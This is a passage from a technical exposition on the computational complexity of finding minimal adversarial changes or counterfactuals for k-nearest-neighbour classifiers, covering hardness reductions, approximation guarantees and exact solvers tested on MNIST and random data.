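The shortest change is easy to find in the Euclidean problem, but the fewest changes are hard to find in the Hamming problem. These results seem to contradict each other for binary data, where the squared Euclidean distance between two points equals their Hamming distance. Both distances therefore rank the neighbours in the same order, and the shortest binary change also alters the fewest features.

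The difference is that the quadratic program can set a feature to 0.3, whereas a message either contains a word or doesn't. In the ring of five junctions, suppose that features can take any value from 0 to 1 and the extra feature stays at 0. An input is closer to the target than to the guard of street i–j exactly when y_i + y_j is more than ½. The attacker can meet this condition for every street by raising all five junction features to just over ¼, a total change of about 1.25 with a Euclidean length of about 0.56. Convex programming can find this change quickly.

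An attacker who has to use whole words needs three of them. A message can't contain a quarter of each of five words, and rounding the quarters gives either no words or all five. The stored points and the order of the neighbours are the same whether or not fractions are allowed, so the hardness on binary data comes from the ban on fractions.

### L1 distance and the knapsack

The problem can still be hard when features can take fractional values. Barceló and colleagues prove that with L1 distance, L1 cost and numerical features, evasion is NP-complete for every odd k, even when each label has only (k+1)/2 stored points. For k = 1, that is one stored point per label. Voráček and Hein had already proved that a 1-NN classifier with L1 distance and one stored point per label is hard to evade optimally under either L1 or L2 cost.

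Both proofs use the knapsack problem. In the version Barceló and colleagues use, each of n items has a weight and a value, and the question is whether a knapsack with a given capacity can hold at least half the total value. Each item becomes a feature, and the capacity becomes the attacker's budget. The original input is 0 in every feature. In feature i, the target is at wᵢ, the item's weight, and the guard is slightly lower, at wᵢ − γvᵢ, where vᵢ is the item's value and γ is small enough to keep the gap to at most ½.

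As the attacker raises a feature from 0, the input first approaches both stored points at the same rate, which gives no advantage. Once the feature passes the guard's value, the input moves away from the guard while still approaching the target. Raising the feature beyond the target's value gives no further advantage. The full change costs roughly the item's weight and gives an advantage proportional to the item's value, while raising a feature only halfway adds cost without any advantage.

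The guard's lead is initially γ times the total value of the items. Raising feature i all the way reduces the lead by 2γvᵢ, so the attacker has to raise features whose items make up at least half the total value.

Here are three items and a capacity of 7.

| Item | Weight | Value | Target's feature | Guard's feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |

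The total value is 11, so the knapsack must hold items worth at least 5.5. Items 2 and 3 weigh exactly 7 together and are worth 6. The matching input, (0, 4, 3), is at distance 5 from the target and 5.1 from the guard, so it evades the classifier. Item 1 is the most valuable, but it isn't enough by itself, because (5, 0, 0) is at distance 7 from the target and 6.9 from the guard. Using the remaining 2 units on feature 3 reduces both distances by 2, so the guard is still closer.

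The attacker could stop a little short of the target's values, and in this example the minimum cost of evasion is 6.95. The proof still holds, because Barceló and colleagues show how to shift the changes between features until at most one feature is partly raised. Since the weights and the capacity are whole numbers, that one partial change can't make an overweight selection fit.

The region around the target is not convex in this example. The inputs (5, 0, 3) and (0, 4, 3) are both closer to the target than to the guard, but the point halfway between them, (2.5, 2, 3), is closer to the guard. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) makes the same distinction between Euclidean distance, under which each stored point's region is always convex, and the other L_p distances, under which it may not be.

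The hardness with only two stored points depends on numbers with many digits. A standard table-filling method solves the knapsack problem in time proportional to the number of items times the capacity, which is fast unless the capacity is enormous. Image pixels usually have only 256 possible values, so an attacker facing two stored points would have little difficulty. The two-point case is also easy when every changed feature counts equally, because all the items weigh the same and the attacker can take the most valuable first.

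Voráček and Hein show that L-infinity cost makes the problem easy under L1 distance when k = 1, with any number of guards. This cost counts only the largest change to any feature, so an attacker who moves one feature by ε can move all the others by up to ε at no extra cost. Moving a feature towards the target brings the input closer to the target by the amount moved, and closer to any guard by at most that amount. The attacker should therefore move every feature towards the target as far as ε allows, stopping at the target's value. No other input within ε does better against any of the guards, so the attacker only has to find the smallest ε that works. In the three-item example, it is 3.95.

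### Choosing features and choosing values

An attacker with a feature budget has to decide which features to change and what values to give them. For a 1-NN with Hamming or L1 distance, all the difficulty lies in choosing the features. Barceló and colleagues show that, given a list of features to change, the attacker only needs to try copying each target point's values into those features. With 500 target points, 500 attempts are enough to determine whether changing those features can work.

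Under Euclidean distance, copying feature values isn't always enough, and overshooting them can help, as in the hitting-set construction. But once the features are chosen, linear programming finds suitable values in polynomial time for any fixed k, so the hard part is still choosing the features.

At k = 3, choosing the new feature values also becomes hard under Hamming and L1 distance. Barceló and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether *any* input gets the other label, even if the attacker can change every feature without limit. This question is trivial for k = 1, because copying a training point with the other label works unless a point with the original label is in the same place.

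Their proof for L1 distance at k = 3 needs only four stored points, if repeats are allowed. For a list of whole numbers v₁, …, vₙ, one target is at the origin and the other is at (2v₁, …, 2vₙ). Two guards are both at the midpoint, (v₁, …, vₙ). The three nearest points vote, so the attacker wins only if the point left out is a guard. Both targets must therefore be at least as close as the guards, with ties going to the attacker.

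In each feature, the attacker can favour one target by vᵢ at the expense of the other. To keep both targets close enough, the attacker must split the numbers vᵢ into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, the input (6, 0, 0) is at distance 6 from all four stored points, and the attacker wins the tie. The numbers 3, 1 and 1 can't be split this way, so no input gets the targets' label. Even an attacker with an unlimited budget faces this problem, so L-infinity cost no longer makes evasion easy once k is 3 or more.

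For Hamming distance, the proof uses vertex cover again. At k = 3 there are two targets, one with 0s in all the vertex features and one with 1s. The attacker's point must stay close to both, which limits how many of its vertex features can be 0. The guards, which come from the edges, then force the vertices whose features are 0 to form a cover. This limit comes from the data, as the problem sets no limit on how many features the attacker can change.

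### Small budgets and small data sets

With a fixed budget, trying every set of features takes polynomial time, and it is practical when the budget is small. For example, 100 features and a budget of 2 give only 4,950 pairs. With binary features, each set determines the altered input, so trying every set works for every k. With numerical features, the attacker also has to find new values for the features in each set, by copying for L1 distance with k = 1 or by linear programming for Euclidean distance.

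The binary problem can also be solved in polynomial time when the number of stored points is fixed. Two features are interchangeable if every stored point that differs from x in one also differs from x in the other. Flipping either has the same effect on every distance, so the attacker only has to decide how many features to flip in each group of interchangeable features. In the five-word spam example, words 1 and 2 are interchangeable because the target and the first guard contain both and the second guard contains neither.

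With three stored points there are at most eight types. If 100 features are spread evenly among them, the attacker has to check about 1.1 billion combinations instead of roughly 10³⁰ possible inputs. But each extra stored point doubles the maximum number of types, so ten points allow 1,024 types and the method is useless. The method also fails for numerical features, because every feature can have its own pair of values. This is why the knapsack proof needs only two stored points.

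### L-infinity and the other distances

A classifier can also use L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference between two points in any single feature. Voráček and Hein prove that evading a 1-NN classifier with this distance is NP-hard under L1, L2 and L-infinity cost when input features must stay between 0 and 1. They translate a 3-SAT formula into stored points with one feature per variable and one extra feature. The target is 0 in every variable's feature and 3 in the extra one, so every permitted input is at least 2 away from it.

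Each clause gives a guard whose features are −1 for variables that appear unnegated in the clause, 2 for those that appear negated, and 0 for the rest. A permitted input is at most 2 away from this guard, and is exactly 2 away only if it satisfies the clause. The attacker can therefore tie with every guard only by satisfying every clause. Finding any successful input is already hard, however the changes are measured, so the proof also covers a limit on the number of features changed.

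This construction puts stored points outside the range allowed for inputs, which would not happen in a real collection of images. Under L-infinity cost, the construction works without the range limit. If every feature of x is ½ and the budget is ½, the budget keeps every feature between 0 and 1.

The table lists the results for two labels. "With repeats" means that for k above 1, the proof stores some points more than once.

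| Distance | Cost | k | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming, binary features | Changed features | Every odd k | NP-complete |
| Euclidean | L1, L2 or L-infinity | Any fixed odd k | Polynomial, with a power that grows with k |
| Euclidean | L2 | Part of the input | NP-complete |
| Euclidean | Changed features | Every odd k, with repeats | NP-complete |
| L1 | L1 | Every odd k | NP-complete |
| L1 | L2 | Every odd k, with repeats | NP-hard |
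| L1 | Changed features | Every odd k, with repeats | NP-hard |
| L1 | L-infinity | 1 | Polynomial |
| L1 | L-infinity | 3 or more, with repeats | NP-hard |
| L-infinity, inputs from 0 to 1 | Any of the four | Every odd k, with repeats | NP-hard |
| L_p, p finite and above 2 | Changed features | Every odd k, with repeats | NP-hard |
| L_p, p finite and above 2 | L_p | Every odd k | Open |

The open case in the last row comes from Barceló and colleagues, who ask whether Euclidean distance is the only L_p distance for which the closest counterfactual is easy to find. An earlier theorem by Voráček and Hein settles the question for L-infinity, but no published proof seems to settle it for finite values such as p = 3 or p = 4.

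The method for Euclidean distance doesn't carry over. At p = 4, comparing two distances cancels the fourth powers of y but leaves the cubes, so the boundary between two stored points is generally curved. Curved boundaries don't prove that the problem is hard, since the boundaries under L1 distance are bent too, and L-infinity cost is still easy there for k = 1. Voráček and Hein have a partial result for every finite p, for a single target, a single guard and L-infinity cost. The best attack moves every feature by the same amount in the direction from the guard to the target, and a binary search finds that amount to any accuracy. With several guards, these directions can conflict.

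## How close to the optimum can a fast method be guaranteed to get?

An attacker who can't find the smallest evasion might accept one that is nearly as small. The approximation ratio of a method is the number of features it changes divided by the smallest number that would work, in the worst case. A method with ratio 2 never changes more than twice as many features as necessary.

For binary features, Hamming distance and k = 1, a simple method guarantees a ratio of about the natural logarithm of the number of guards, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably better one unless P = NP. For k = 3 and above, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any finite ratio unless P = NP.

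Artelt and colleagues point out that most research on counterfactuals is only about exact computation. The two logarithmic results for k = 1 are published theorems about covering problems. No published paper seems to state them for nearest neighbours, but translating them takes only a few lines.

### Guards as demands

For k = 1 and a chosen target q, the earlier covering argument gives a list A_p of useful features, and a minimum number r_p of them to flip, for each guard p that starts level with q or ahead of it. A_p contains the features in which p agrees with x and q doesn't, and r_p is half of p's lead, rounded down, plus one.

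Set zᵢ to 1 if the attacker flips feature i and to 0 otherwise. The problem is then

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i z_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in A_p} z_i \ge r_p \text{ for every such guard } p,\qquad z_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

This is the set multicover problem, in the form used by *Set Covering with Our Eyes Wide Shut* (2023). The elements here are the guards, and each feature is the set of guards it helps against. When every demand is 1, the problem becomes set cover, in which the goal is to pick the fewest sets that together contain every element. Hitting set is the same problem as set cover, except that it lists the features for each guard instead of the guards for each feature.

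Barceló and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for use in a solver. The altered input must agree with q in more than half of the features where q and p differ.

### Flipping whatever helps most

At each step, the greedy method flips the feature that helps against the most guards whose requirements are still unmet. It stops when every requirement is met. The attacker runs it once for each target point and keeps the smallest set of flips. With 500 targets, 500 guards and 100 features, even an unoptimized implementation needs at most 2.5 billion simple checks, which a computer can do in seconds.

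The method doesn't always find the optimum. For example, suppose a town has three streets leading out of a central junction, each ending at another junction from which one more street runs to a dead end. Counting the dead ends as junctions, the town has seven junctions and six streets. For k = 1, the graph construction turns it into a classifier with eight features, one target and six guards, and each guard requires one flip.

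The greedy method first flips the feature for the central junction, because it helps against three guards and no other feature helps against more than two. The guards for the three dead-end streets remain unbeaten. No feature helps against more than one of them, so the method needs three more flips, four in all. Flipping the features for the three junctions around the centre would have beaten all six guards with three flips. On the ring of five streets, the greedy method does find the minimum of three.

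The greedy method meets every demand after at most roughly b ln R₀ flips, where b is the number of changes in the smallest evasion for this target and R₀ is the sum of the unmet demands at the start. Let R be the sum of the demands still unmet at any point. The changes in the smallest evasion that the attacker hasn't yet made would meet all of these demands. There are at most b such changes, so at least one helps against R/b guards or more. The greedy choice helps against at least as many, so each flip reduces R by at least a fraction 1/b.

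The published analyses replace the total demand with the number of guards. *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage* (2019) credits Johnson with a ratio of 1 + ln m for set cover with m elements, and reports the same ratio for set multicover. *Approximation Algorithm for the Partial Set Multi-Cover Problem* (2018) traces a finer version to Dobson and to Rajagopalan and Vazirani. In that version the ratio is

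$$H(\Delta)=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1\Delta,$$

where Δ is the largest number of guards that any single feature helps against. In the town, Δ is 3, so the guarantee is 1.83, and the actual ratio was 1.33.

Evasion adds the restriction that each feature can be flipped only once, so a guard that requires two flips needs two different features. *When the Optimum is also Blind* (2017) calls this version constrained set multicover and proves the ratio H(m) for a generalisation of it. Trying every target preserves the guarantee, because the smallest evasion reaches one of them.

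The guarantee is weak in practice. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, or about 6,000 per digit. With 6,000 guards, H(m) is about 9.3. If the smallest evasion changes 13 pixels, as in the example of the 4 that becomes a 9, the theorem guarantees only that the greedy method changes at most 120, though it may well change far fewer.

### When the lists are short

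Some data sets allow a better guarantee. According to *Approximate Hypergraph Vertex Cover and generalized Tuza's conjecture* (2020), the greedy algorithm's approximation ratio for set cover drops to 1 + (ln m)/2 when no two sets share more than one element. Classifiers built from graphs satisfy this condition because any two vertices have at most one edge between them.

For those classifiers, an even simpler method has ratio 2. The attacker picks any guard that is still ahead, flips both features on its list, and repeats. The picked lists never overlap, and every evasion must flip at least one feature from each, so the attacker flips at most twice as many features as necessary. On the ring, this method makes four changes, while the minimum is three.

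Linear programming extends the idea to longer lists and larger demands. Letting each zᵢ take any value from 0 to 1 makes the program above solvable in polynomial time. Let h be half the distance from q to the furthest guard with a positive demand, rounded up. The attacker solves the program and flips every feature i for which zᵢ is at least 1/h.

This meets every demand because at least r_p features on each guard's list reach 1/h. If only r_p − 1 did, they would contribute at most r_p − 1 to the sum. That leaves |A_p| − r_p + 1 features, which is half of d(p, q), rounded up, and so at most h. Each of these is below 1/h, so together they would add less than 1, and the sum would fall short of r_p. Rounding up multiplies the total by at most h, so the ratio is h. In the graph construction every guard is 3 steps from the target, which gives a ratio of 2. If a target image differs from some of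 its guards in 100 pixels, the ratio is 50 or more, and the greedy guarantee is better.

### Why the logarithm is the limit

The graph construction has one guard for each edge, so it encodes only lists of two features. A small change lets it encode lists of any length, and therefore any hitting-set problem. The modified construction has one feature for each of the n elements, plus some padding features.

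- The original input x is 0 everywhere.
- The target q is 1 in every element feature and 0 in the padding.
- Each given set A yields a guard that is 0 on A, 1 in all the other element features, and 1 in |A| − 1 of the padding features.

The target q is n steps from x. The guard for a set A is (n − |A|) + (|A| − 1) = n − 1 steps from x, whatever the size of A. Every guard is therefore one step closer to x than q is, and evasion requires flipping at least one feature in each guard's set. Flipping a padding feature doesn't help, because it moves the input one step away from q and at most one step away from any guard. The smallest evasion therefore has exactly as many changes as the smallest hitting set has elements. When |A| = 2, there is one padding feature, the "extra feature" of the original construction.

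Because the sizes match exactly, any approximation ratio achievable for evasion is also achievable for hitting set, and hence for set cover. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that for every α > 0 it is NP-hard to approximate set cover within a factor of (1 − α) ln n. In their proof, n is the number of elements to cover, each of which becomes a guard in the evasion problem. An earlier theorem by Uriel Feige gave the same limit but needed a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The greedy method's worst-case guarantee is therefore essentially the best possible for k = 1.

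The hard cases consist of many gadgets. Each gadget is a group of elements with many different ways of dividing it into D parts. The D parts of a single division cover the gadget, but covering it with parts from different divisions takes nearly D times the logarithm of the gadget's size. The reduction starts from a logical formula. If some assignment satisfies the formula, a cover can use a single division in every gadget. If none does, every cover has to mix divisions in many gadgets and is larger by almost the full logarithmic factor. In the resulting classifiers, the minimum number of feature changes the attacker needs is either some number b or nearly b ln n, and telling the two cases apart is NP-hard.

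More computing time allows a better ratio. Dinur and Steurer show that reaching (1 − α) ln n for set cover takes time 2^(n^Θ(α)), where the power of n grows in proportion to α. Slightly improving on the greedy ratio therefore takes far less time than finding an exact solution. The lower bound on the time assumes that some problems in NP need more than 2^(n^o(1)) steps. This assumption is weaker than the exponential time hypothesis, so it could hold even if the hypothesis is false.

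The limit also applies to a 1-NN classifier with Euclidean distance and numerical features when the attacker minimises the number of features changed, because the reduction from hitting set for that case also preserves the optimum. Artelt and colleagues cite a similar limit for neural networks, a 2018 theorem by Weng and colleagues that rules out approximation ratios below roughly ln n for ReLU networks with n neurons when changes are measured by L1 distance.

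### A guarantee from two distances

A cruder guarantee needs only two numbers: the distance g from x to the nearest guard and the distance t from x to the nearest target. Suppose an evasion y costs c changes. Some target q is then closer to y than the nearest guard p is. By the triangle inequality,

$$t \le d(x,q) \le c+d(y,q) < c+d(y,p) \le c+(c+g),$$

so c is more than (t − g)/2. Copying the nearest target always works when k = 1, unless a guard is in exactly the same place, and it costs t. Copying therefore has a ratio of at most

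$$\frac{2t}{t-g}.$$

Voráček and Hein published the lower bound for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which includes Hamming distance. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, trace the quantity itself to an earlier paper by Crammer and colleagues (2002), who used it to study how well classifiers based on a few representative points generalise to new data. Saralajew and colleagues showed in 2020 that it also limits what an attacker can do.

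If x is itself a stored point, then g = 0 and the ratio is at most 2, however many guards there are. A spammer who starts from a message already in the filter's training data can therefore copy the nearest legitimate message and make at most twice as many changes as necessary. With g = 10 and t = 100, the ratio is at most 2.2. The greedy method has the same guarantee, because it flips at most t features when it aims for the nearest target.

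The bound is useless when g and t are nearly equal. On the ring, g = 4 and t = 5, so the bound shows only that at least one change is necessary, and the guaranteed ratio, 2t/(t − g), is 10. The true minimum is three changes, so the actual ratio for copying is 5/3. Every classifier built from a hitting-set problem has g = n − 1 and t = n, which makes the guaranteed ratio 2n.

The attacker can also stop copying before reaching q. Let s be the distance from q to the nearest guard. An input less than s/2 steps from q is closer to q than to any guard. An attacker who flips the differing features, in any order, therefore succeeds by the time the number of flips exceeds t − s/2. The table compares these bounds with the true minimum.

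| Example | g | t | Lower bound | Enough in any order | Full copy | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word message | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Ring of five streets | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Town with six streets | 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

For numerical features, Voráček and Hein improve the lower bound by computing, for each target, how far the attacker must move to beat each guard on its own. If x is at 0 on a line, a guard at 1 and a target at 2, the attacker must move 1.5 units, while the triangle inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.5. With Hamming distance, this refinement doesn't improve the bound, because the number of flips needed to beat a guard depends only on its lead, and the nearest guard always has the largest lead.

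The linear program gives better lower bounds because it accounts for all the guards together. On the ring, its best solution sets all five junction features to ½, for a total of 2.5. No evasion can use fewer changes than this total, and changes come in whole numbers, so three changes are necessary. This gives a defender a quickly checkable proof that two changes are too few. According to *Approximation Algorithm for the Partial Set Multi-Cover Problem*, the analysis by Rajagopalan and Vazirani also shows that the true optimum is at most the linear program's optimum multiplied by the factor in the greedy guarantee.

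### Three or more neighbours

All these guarantees assume that the attacker can copy a target point. At k = 3 the attacker needs two targets among the three nearest points, but copying one target guarantees only one of them. The second target may be far away, with non-target points clustered around both.

This happens in the construction that Barceló and colleagues use to prove hardness at k = 3. For the ring, with three cameras allowed, the construction has eight features, two targets at 00000101 and 11111010, and 15 guards, three for each street. The original input is 00000000, and ties count in the attacker's favour.

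| Input | First target | Second target | Nearest guard | Second-nearest guard | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000000 (original) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | guards' |
| 00000101 (copy of first target) | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 | guards' |
| 11111010 (copy of second target) | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | guards' |
| 01001000 (flip 2 and 5) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | targets' |

Both copies fail, although two well-chosen flips are enough. The successful input is halfway between the targets. Its features for junctions 1, 3 and 4 are still 0, and these three junctions form a vertex cover. If every pair of the five junctions were joined by a street, three cameras would be too few, and none of the 256 possible inputs would get the targets' label.

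Deciding whether any input gets the other label is NP-complete for k = 3 and for every larger odd k. Barceló and colleagues state this as a result about explanations. It is hard to check whether fixing a set of features guarantees the label whatever values the other features take, even if the set is empty.

Unless P = NP, this rules out any finite approximation ratio for a polynomial-time method, even one as large as 2ⁿ. A method with a finite ratio must return a successful input whenever one exists, so running the classifier on its answer would settle whether one exists, which is an NP-complete question.

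Artelt and colleagues prove a similar result for their k-NN regressor, which outputs 0 only if the input satisfies a logical formula. Their attacker minimises the squared error of the prediction plus a weighted cost of the changes. They make the regressor's other outputs so large that any answer within a factor of 2^p(n) of the optimum, for a given polynomial p, must satisfy the formula. They state the theorem for k-NN models in general, but it can't extend to 1-NN classification with the number of changes as the cost, because the greedy method is guaranteed to come within a logarithmic factor of the optimum there.

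At k = 3, the problem stays hard to approximate even when an evasion is certain to exist. We can extend the example by adding 1,000 features to the original eight, set to 0 in x and all the stored points, and then adding two nearly identical targets that are 1 in all the new features. Copying one of these new targets always works and takes about 1,000 changes. For the ring, two changes are still enough. For the town in which every pair of junctions has a street, the original two targets can't produce an evasion on their own, so the attacker must get close to at least one of the new ones, which takes at least 496 changes. A method with a ratio below 248 could therefore distinguish the two towns. With larger graphs and longer blocks, the same argument makes it NP-hard to achieve a ratio of N^0.99, where N is the number of features. Copying one of the distant targets already achieves a ratio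 of at most N.

An attacker who already has a successful input can still judge how close it is to the optimum. For larger k, the triangle inequality gives the same lower bound as before if g and t are the distances to the (k+1)/2-th nearest guard and the (k+1)/2-th nearest target. In the eight-feature example, g is 4 and t is 6, so at least one change is necessary, and the two-flip evasion uses at most twice the minimum number of changes.

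## Can the exact optimum still be computed in practice?

The exact optimum can often be computed for small and medium-sized data sets. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a collection of emails or photographs may be much easier than the stored points that the proofs construct from graphs and formulas.

An exact solver has to find an evasion and also show that no smaller one exists, which is often harder. In the example from Barceló and colleagues, changing 13 pixels makes the classifier label a handwritten 4 as a 9. Anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the new image, but confirming by brute force that 12 pixels are too few would mean trying about 10²⁶ sets of pixels.

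### Asking a satisfiability solver

A satisfiability solver takes a list of conditions on true/false variables and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist. It tries a value for a variable, works out what follows, and records the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating it.

To use such a solver for k = 1 and Hamming distance, Barceló and colleagues introduce one variable for each feature of the altered input y and one for each target point. The variable c_q for a target q means that y is closer to q than to every guard. At least one c_q must be true.

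The remaining conditions compare q with one guard p at a time. Features in which q and p agree add the same amount to both distances, so only the set D of features in which they differ matters. The input is closer to q exactly when it agrees with q on more than half of D:

$$c_q \;\Rightarrow\; |\{i\in D : y_i=q_i\}| \;\ge\; \lfloor |D|/2\rfloor+1.$$

In the five-word spam example, the target is q = 11110 and the first guard is p₁ = 11001. They differ in words 3, 4 and 5, and q contains words 3 and 4 but not word 5. The condition for this pair is therefore

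$$y_3+y_4+(1-y_5)\ge 2.$$

The second guard, 00111, differs from q in words 1, 2 and 5, which gives

$$y_1+y_2+(1-y_5)\ge 2.$$

For the original message, 00000, the left side is 1 in both cases, so both guards are ahead. The last condition, y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ + y₅ ≤ b, limits the number of added words to b. With b = 1, the solver finds a contradiction, because a message without word 5 needs one of words 1 and 2 and one of words 3 and 4, and a message with word 5 needs all four other words too. With b = 2, the solver finds a solution such as 10100, so the minimum is two.

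For larger problems, the attacker can use binary search to find the smallest b that allows evasion, or count up from 1 if the answer is likely to be small. A "no" answer at b − 1 proves that the evasion found at b is optimal.

A cardinality constraint requires at least a given number of conditions to be true. Most satisfiability solvers need these constraints rewritten as many simple clauses, but Barceló and colleagues use a recent solver, cardinality-cadical, that handles them directly. The encoding still needs one constraint for each target-guard pair, so 500 targets and 500 guards require 250,000 constraints.

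### The same question as an integer program

The second encoding is an integer quadratic program. It minimizes the number of changes from x to a 0/1 vector y while keeping d⁻, the distance from y to the nearest target, less than d⁺, the distance from y to the nearest guard. To make d⁻ the smallest target distance, the program requires it to be no larger than the distance to any target, and adds a 0/1 variable for each target. Exactly one of these variables is 1, and d⁻ must be at least as large as the distance to that variable's target. The program defines d⁺ in the same way, so it needs one extra variable per stored point instead of one constraint per pair.

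Gurobi, the commercial solver used in the experiments, works by branch and bound. It first lets the yes/no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and gives a lower bound on the true minimum. It then fixes variables one after another and drops any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best solution found so far.

Barceló and colleagues tested both encodings on a 2020 MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory. They used random data, setting each feature and label to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and varied the number of features from 50 to 350, with 30 runs per setting. They tested the integer program on up to 2,000 stored points and the satisfiability solver on up to 900, and every plotted time was under half a minute. They conclude that computing exact answers is practical for hundreds of features and up to a thousand stored points.

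The integer program scaled significantly better. But Gurobi ran on eight threads and cardinality-cadical on one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the encoding.

Random data may also be an easy test. With 350 random features, most stored points are close to 175 steps from the original input, and the nearest target is typically only a few steps further away than the nearest guard. The attacker then only has to make the target closer than a handful of guards, closing a gap of a few steps for each. If three changes are enough, brute force needs only about 7 million tries.

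### Pruning the L1 problem

For numerical features and L1 distance, exact methods start from a mixed-integer program, in which some variables are yes/no and others can take any value. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2023) introduced it as the first optimisation model for explaining nearest-neighbour classifiers. The continuous variables are the features of y and a radius Δ. Each stored point i also has a yes/no variable λᵢ, which is 1 if the point is among the k nearest to y. Points with λᵢ = 1 must be at most Δ from y, and the others at least Δ. Exactly k points have λᵢ = 1, and at most (k−1)/2 of them may be guards.

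A condition that applies only when λᵢ = 1 isn't linear. The usual trick is to add a large constant M and require

$$d(y,i)\le \Delta+M(1-\lambda_i).$$

If λᵢ is 1, the extra term vanishes. If λᵢ is 0, the right side is so large that the condition holds automatically.

This trick makes the lower bounds weak. Suppose k = 1, M = 20, and the original input is 1 unit from the only guard and 9 units from each of two targets. When the solver allows fractions, it can set λ to ½ for both targets, as if each were half of the nearest neighbour. Each target then has to be within Δ + 10 units of the input. With Δ = 1, both already are, so the input needs no changes and the lower bound is 0.

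Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*, report that the first lower bound is indeed often 0. They make the program smaller, first by removing stored points too far away to matter. If the attacker already has an evasion at distance d from x, a better one must be closer to x. If every input within d of x has at least k stored points within some distance μ, then a stored point more than d + μ from x can never be among the k nearest to any of those inputs, and the solver can ignore it.

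μ can be computed in two ways. The quicker way uses the k nearest neighbours of the known evasion. If these are all within ε of it, then by the triangle inequality they are within 2d + ε of every input within d of x, so the solver can drop every stored point more than 3d + ε from x. The slower way finds each stored point's greatest possible distance from a permitted input within d of x, and takes the k-th smallest of these distances as μ. If x has k stored points within r, the solver can then drop at least every stored point more than 2d + r from x. With d = 10, ε = 5 and r = 4, the cut-off falls from 35 to 24 or less.

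The second idea is to start with an easier problem. Contardo and colleagues leave out most of the guards and merge distant targets into groups, giving each group the distance of its closest member. Both steps can only help the attacker, so the optimum of the easier problem is a lower bound on the true optimum. If the solution also fools the full classifier, it is optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the solution's k nearest neighbours in the full data, adds any missing guards among them, separates any merged targets, and solves again. The lower bound never falls from one round to the next.

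Constraint programming clearly beat the mixed-integer solver. It narrows down the possible values of the variables by logical deduction and doesn't depend on fractional solutions. But it requires whole numbers, so the features had to be scaled and rounded, which can lose some solutions and means the answers are optimal only for the rounded problem.

Contardo and colleagues tested the methods on subsets of nine data sets, with maximum subset sizes ranging from 500 to 4,000 points and k set to 5, 15, 25 or 35. Some features could not change at all, and others, such as age, could only increase. Each run was limited to one processor thread and one hour. The average time fell by 42%, from 780 seconds for the original program to 451 seconds for constraint programming with filtering and the iterative algorithm. These averages count an unfinished run as one hour, and in the published plots no method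 finishes three-quarters of the cases. The true averages are therefore higher, and the reduction could differ from 42%.

On binary features, L1 distance equals Hamming distance, so restricting every feature to 0 or 1 lets the same program also solve the Hamming problem for k = 3 and above, which the two encodings for k = 1 don't cover.

### One quadratic program per target

With Euclidean distance and k = 1, solving one quadratic program per target gives the shortest change in polynomial time, but this can still be slow. According to Wang and colleagues, a commercial solver takes 20 seconds to solve one such program with 6,000 stored points. A single MNIST image has about 54,000 targets, so solving every program this way would take about twelve days. Their algorithm takes less than two seconds per image on average.

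Most of the speed comes from lower bounds, which rule out targets without solving their programs. Each guard gives a linear inequality that the altered input must satisfy. Multiplying these inequalities by non-negative weights and adding them gives a single inequality that every successful input for that target must also satisfy. The distance from x to the boundary of this single inequality is easy to compute, and the attacker must move at least that far. The dual problem is to choose the weights that make this distance as large as possible. Its best value equals the length of the shortest change, provided no guard coincides with the target.

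For example, put x at (0, 0), a target at (2, 2), and guards at (0, 2) and (2, 0). The first guard requires y₁ ≥ 1 and the second y₂ ≥ 1. Either inequality alone implies only that the attacker must move at least 1 unit. Adding them with equal weights gives y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2, whose boundary is 1.41 units from x. The input (1, 1) satisfies both inequalities and is exactly that far from x, so no shorter change exists.

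The algorithm sorts the targets by distance from x and solves the nearest one first, which gives a working attack. It then skips any target for which a single guard forces a longer change than that attack, checking only eight guards per target. On MNIST, this left an average of 2.53 programs to solve per image. Without the sorting, 25.49 remained, and the time per image rose from 8.3 to 36.7 seconds in a test without parallel processing.

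The algorithm also shrinks each remaining program. A guard that is already further from x than the target matters only if the attacker might cross the boundary between guard and target. The algorithm drops the guard if that boundary is further from x than any change worth considering would reach.

A remaining guard can have a positive weight only if it is exactly as far from the best input as the target is. In 100 programs from MNIST, an average of about 50 out of 7,613 guards had positive weights. Wang and colleagues therefore start with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjust the one expected to give the largest improvement. On a tenth of MNIST, this method was more than 60 times as fast as three standard solvers.

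The table compares the exact answer with earlier attacks on 100 correctly classified images from MNIST and 100 from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. It gives the average Euclidean length of the change, and the total time for the 100 MNIST images.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Seconds (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from single guards | 1.370 | 1.073 | 102 |
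| Exact algorithm | 1.491 | 1.128 | 178 |
| Nearest target's program only | 1.530 | 1.142 | 44 |
| Ten nearest targets' programs | 1.491 | 1.128 | 108 |
| Attack on a smoothed copy of the classifier | 1.616 | 1.264 | 164 |
| Straight line towards a nearby image | 1.851 | 1.446 | 145 |
| Best of ten straight lines | 1.755 | 1.413 | 512 |
| Towards the average image of another class | 4.561 | 4.179 | 41 |

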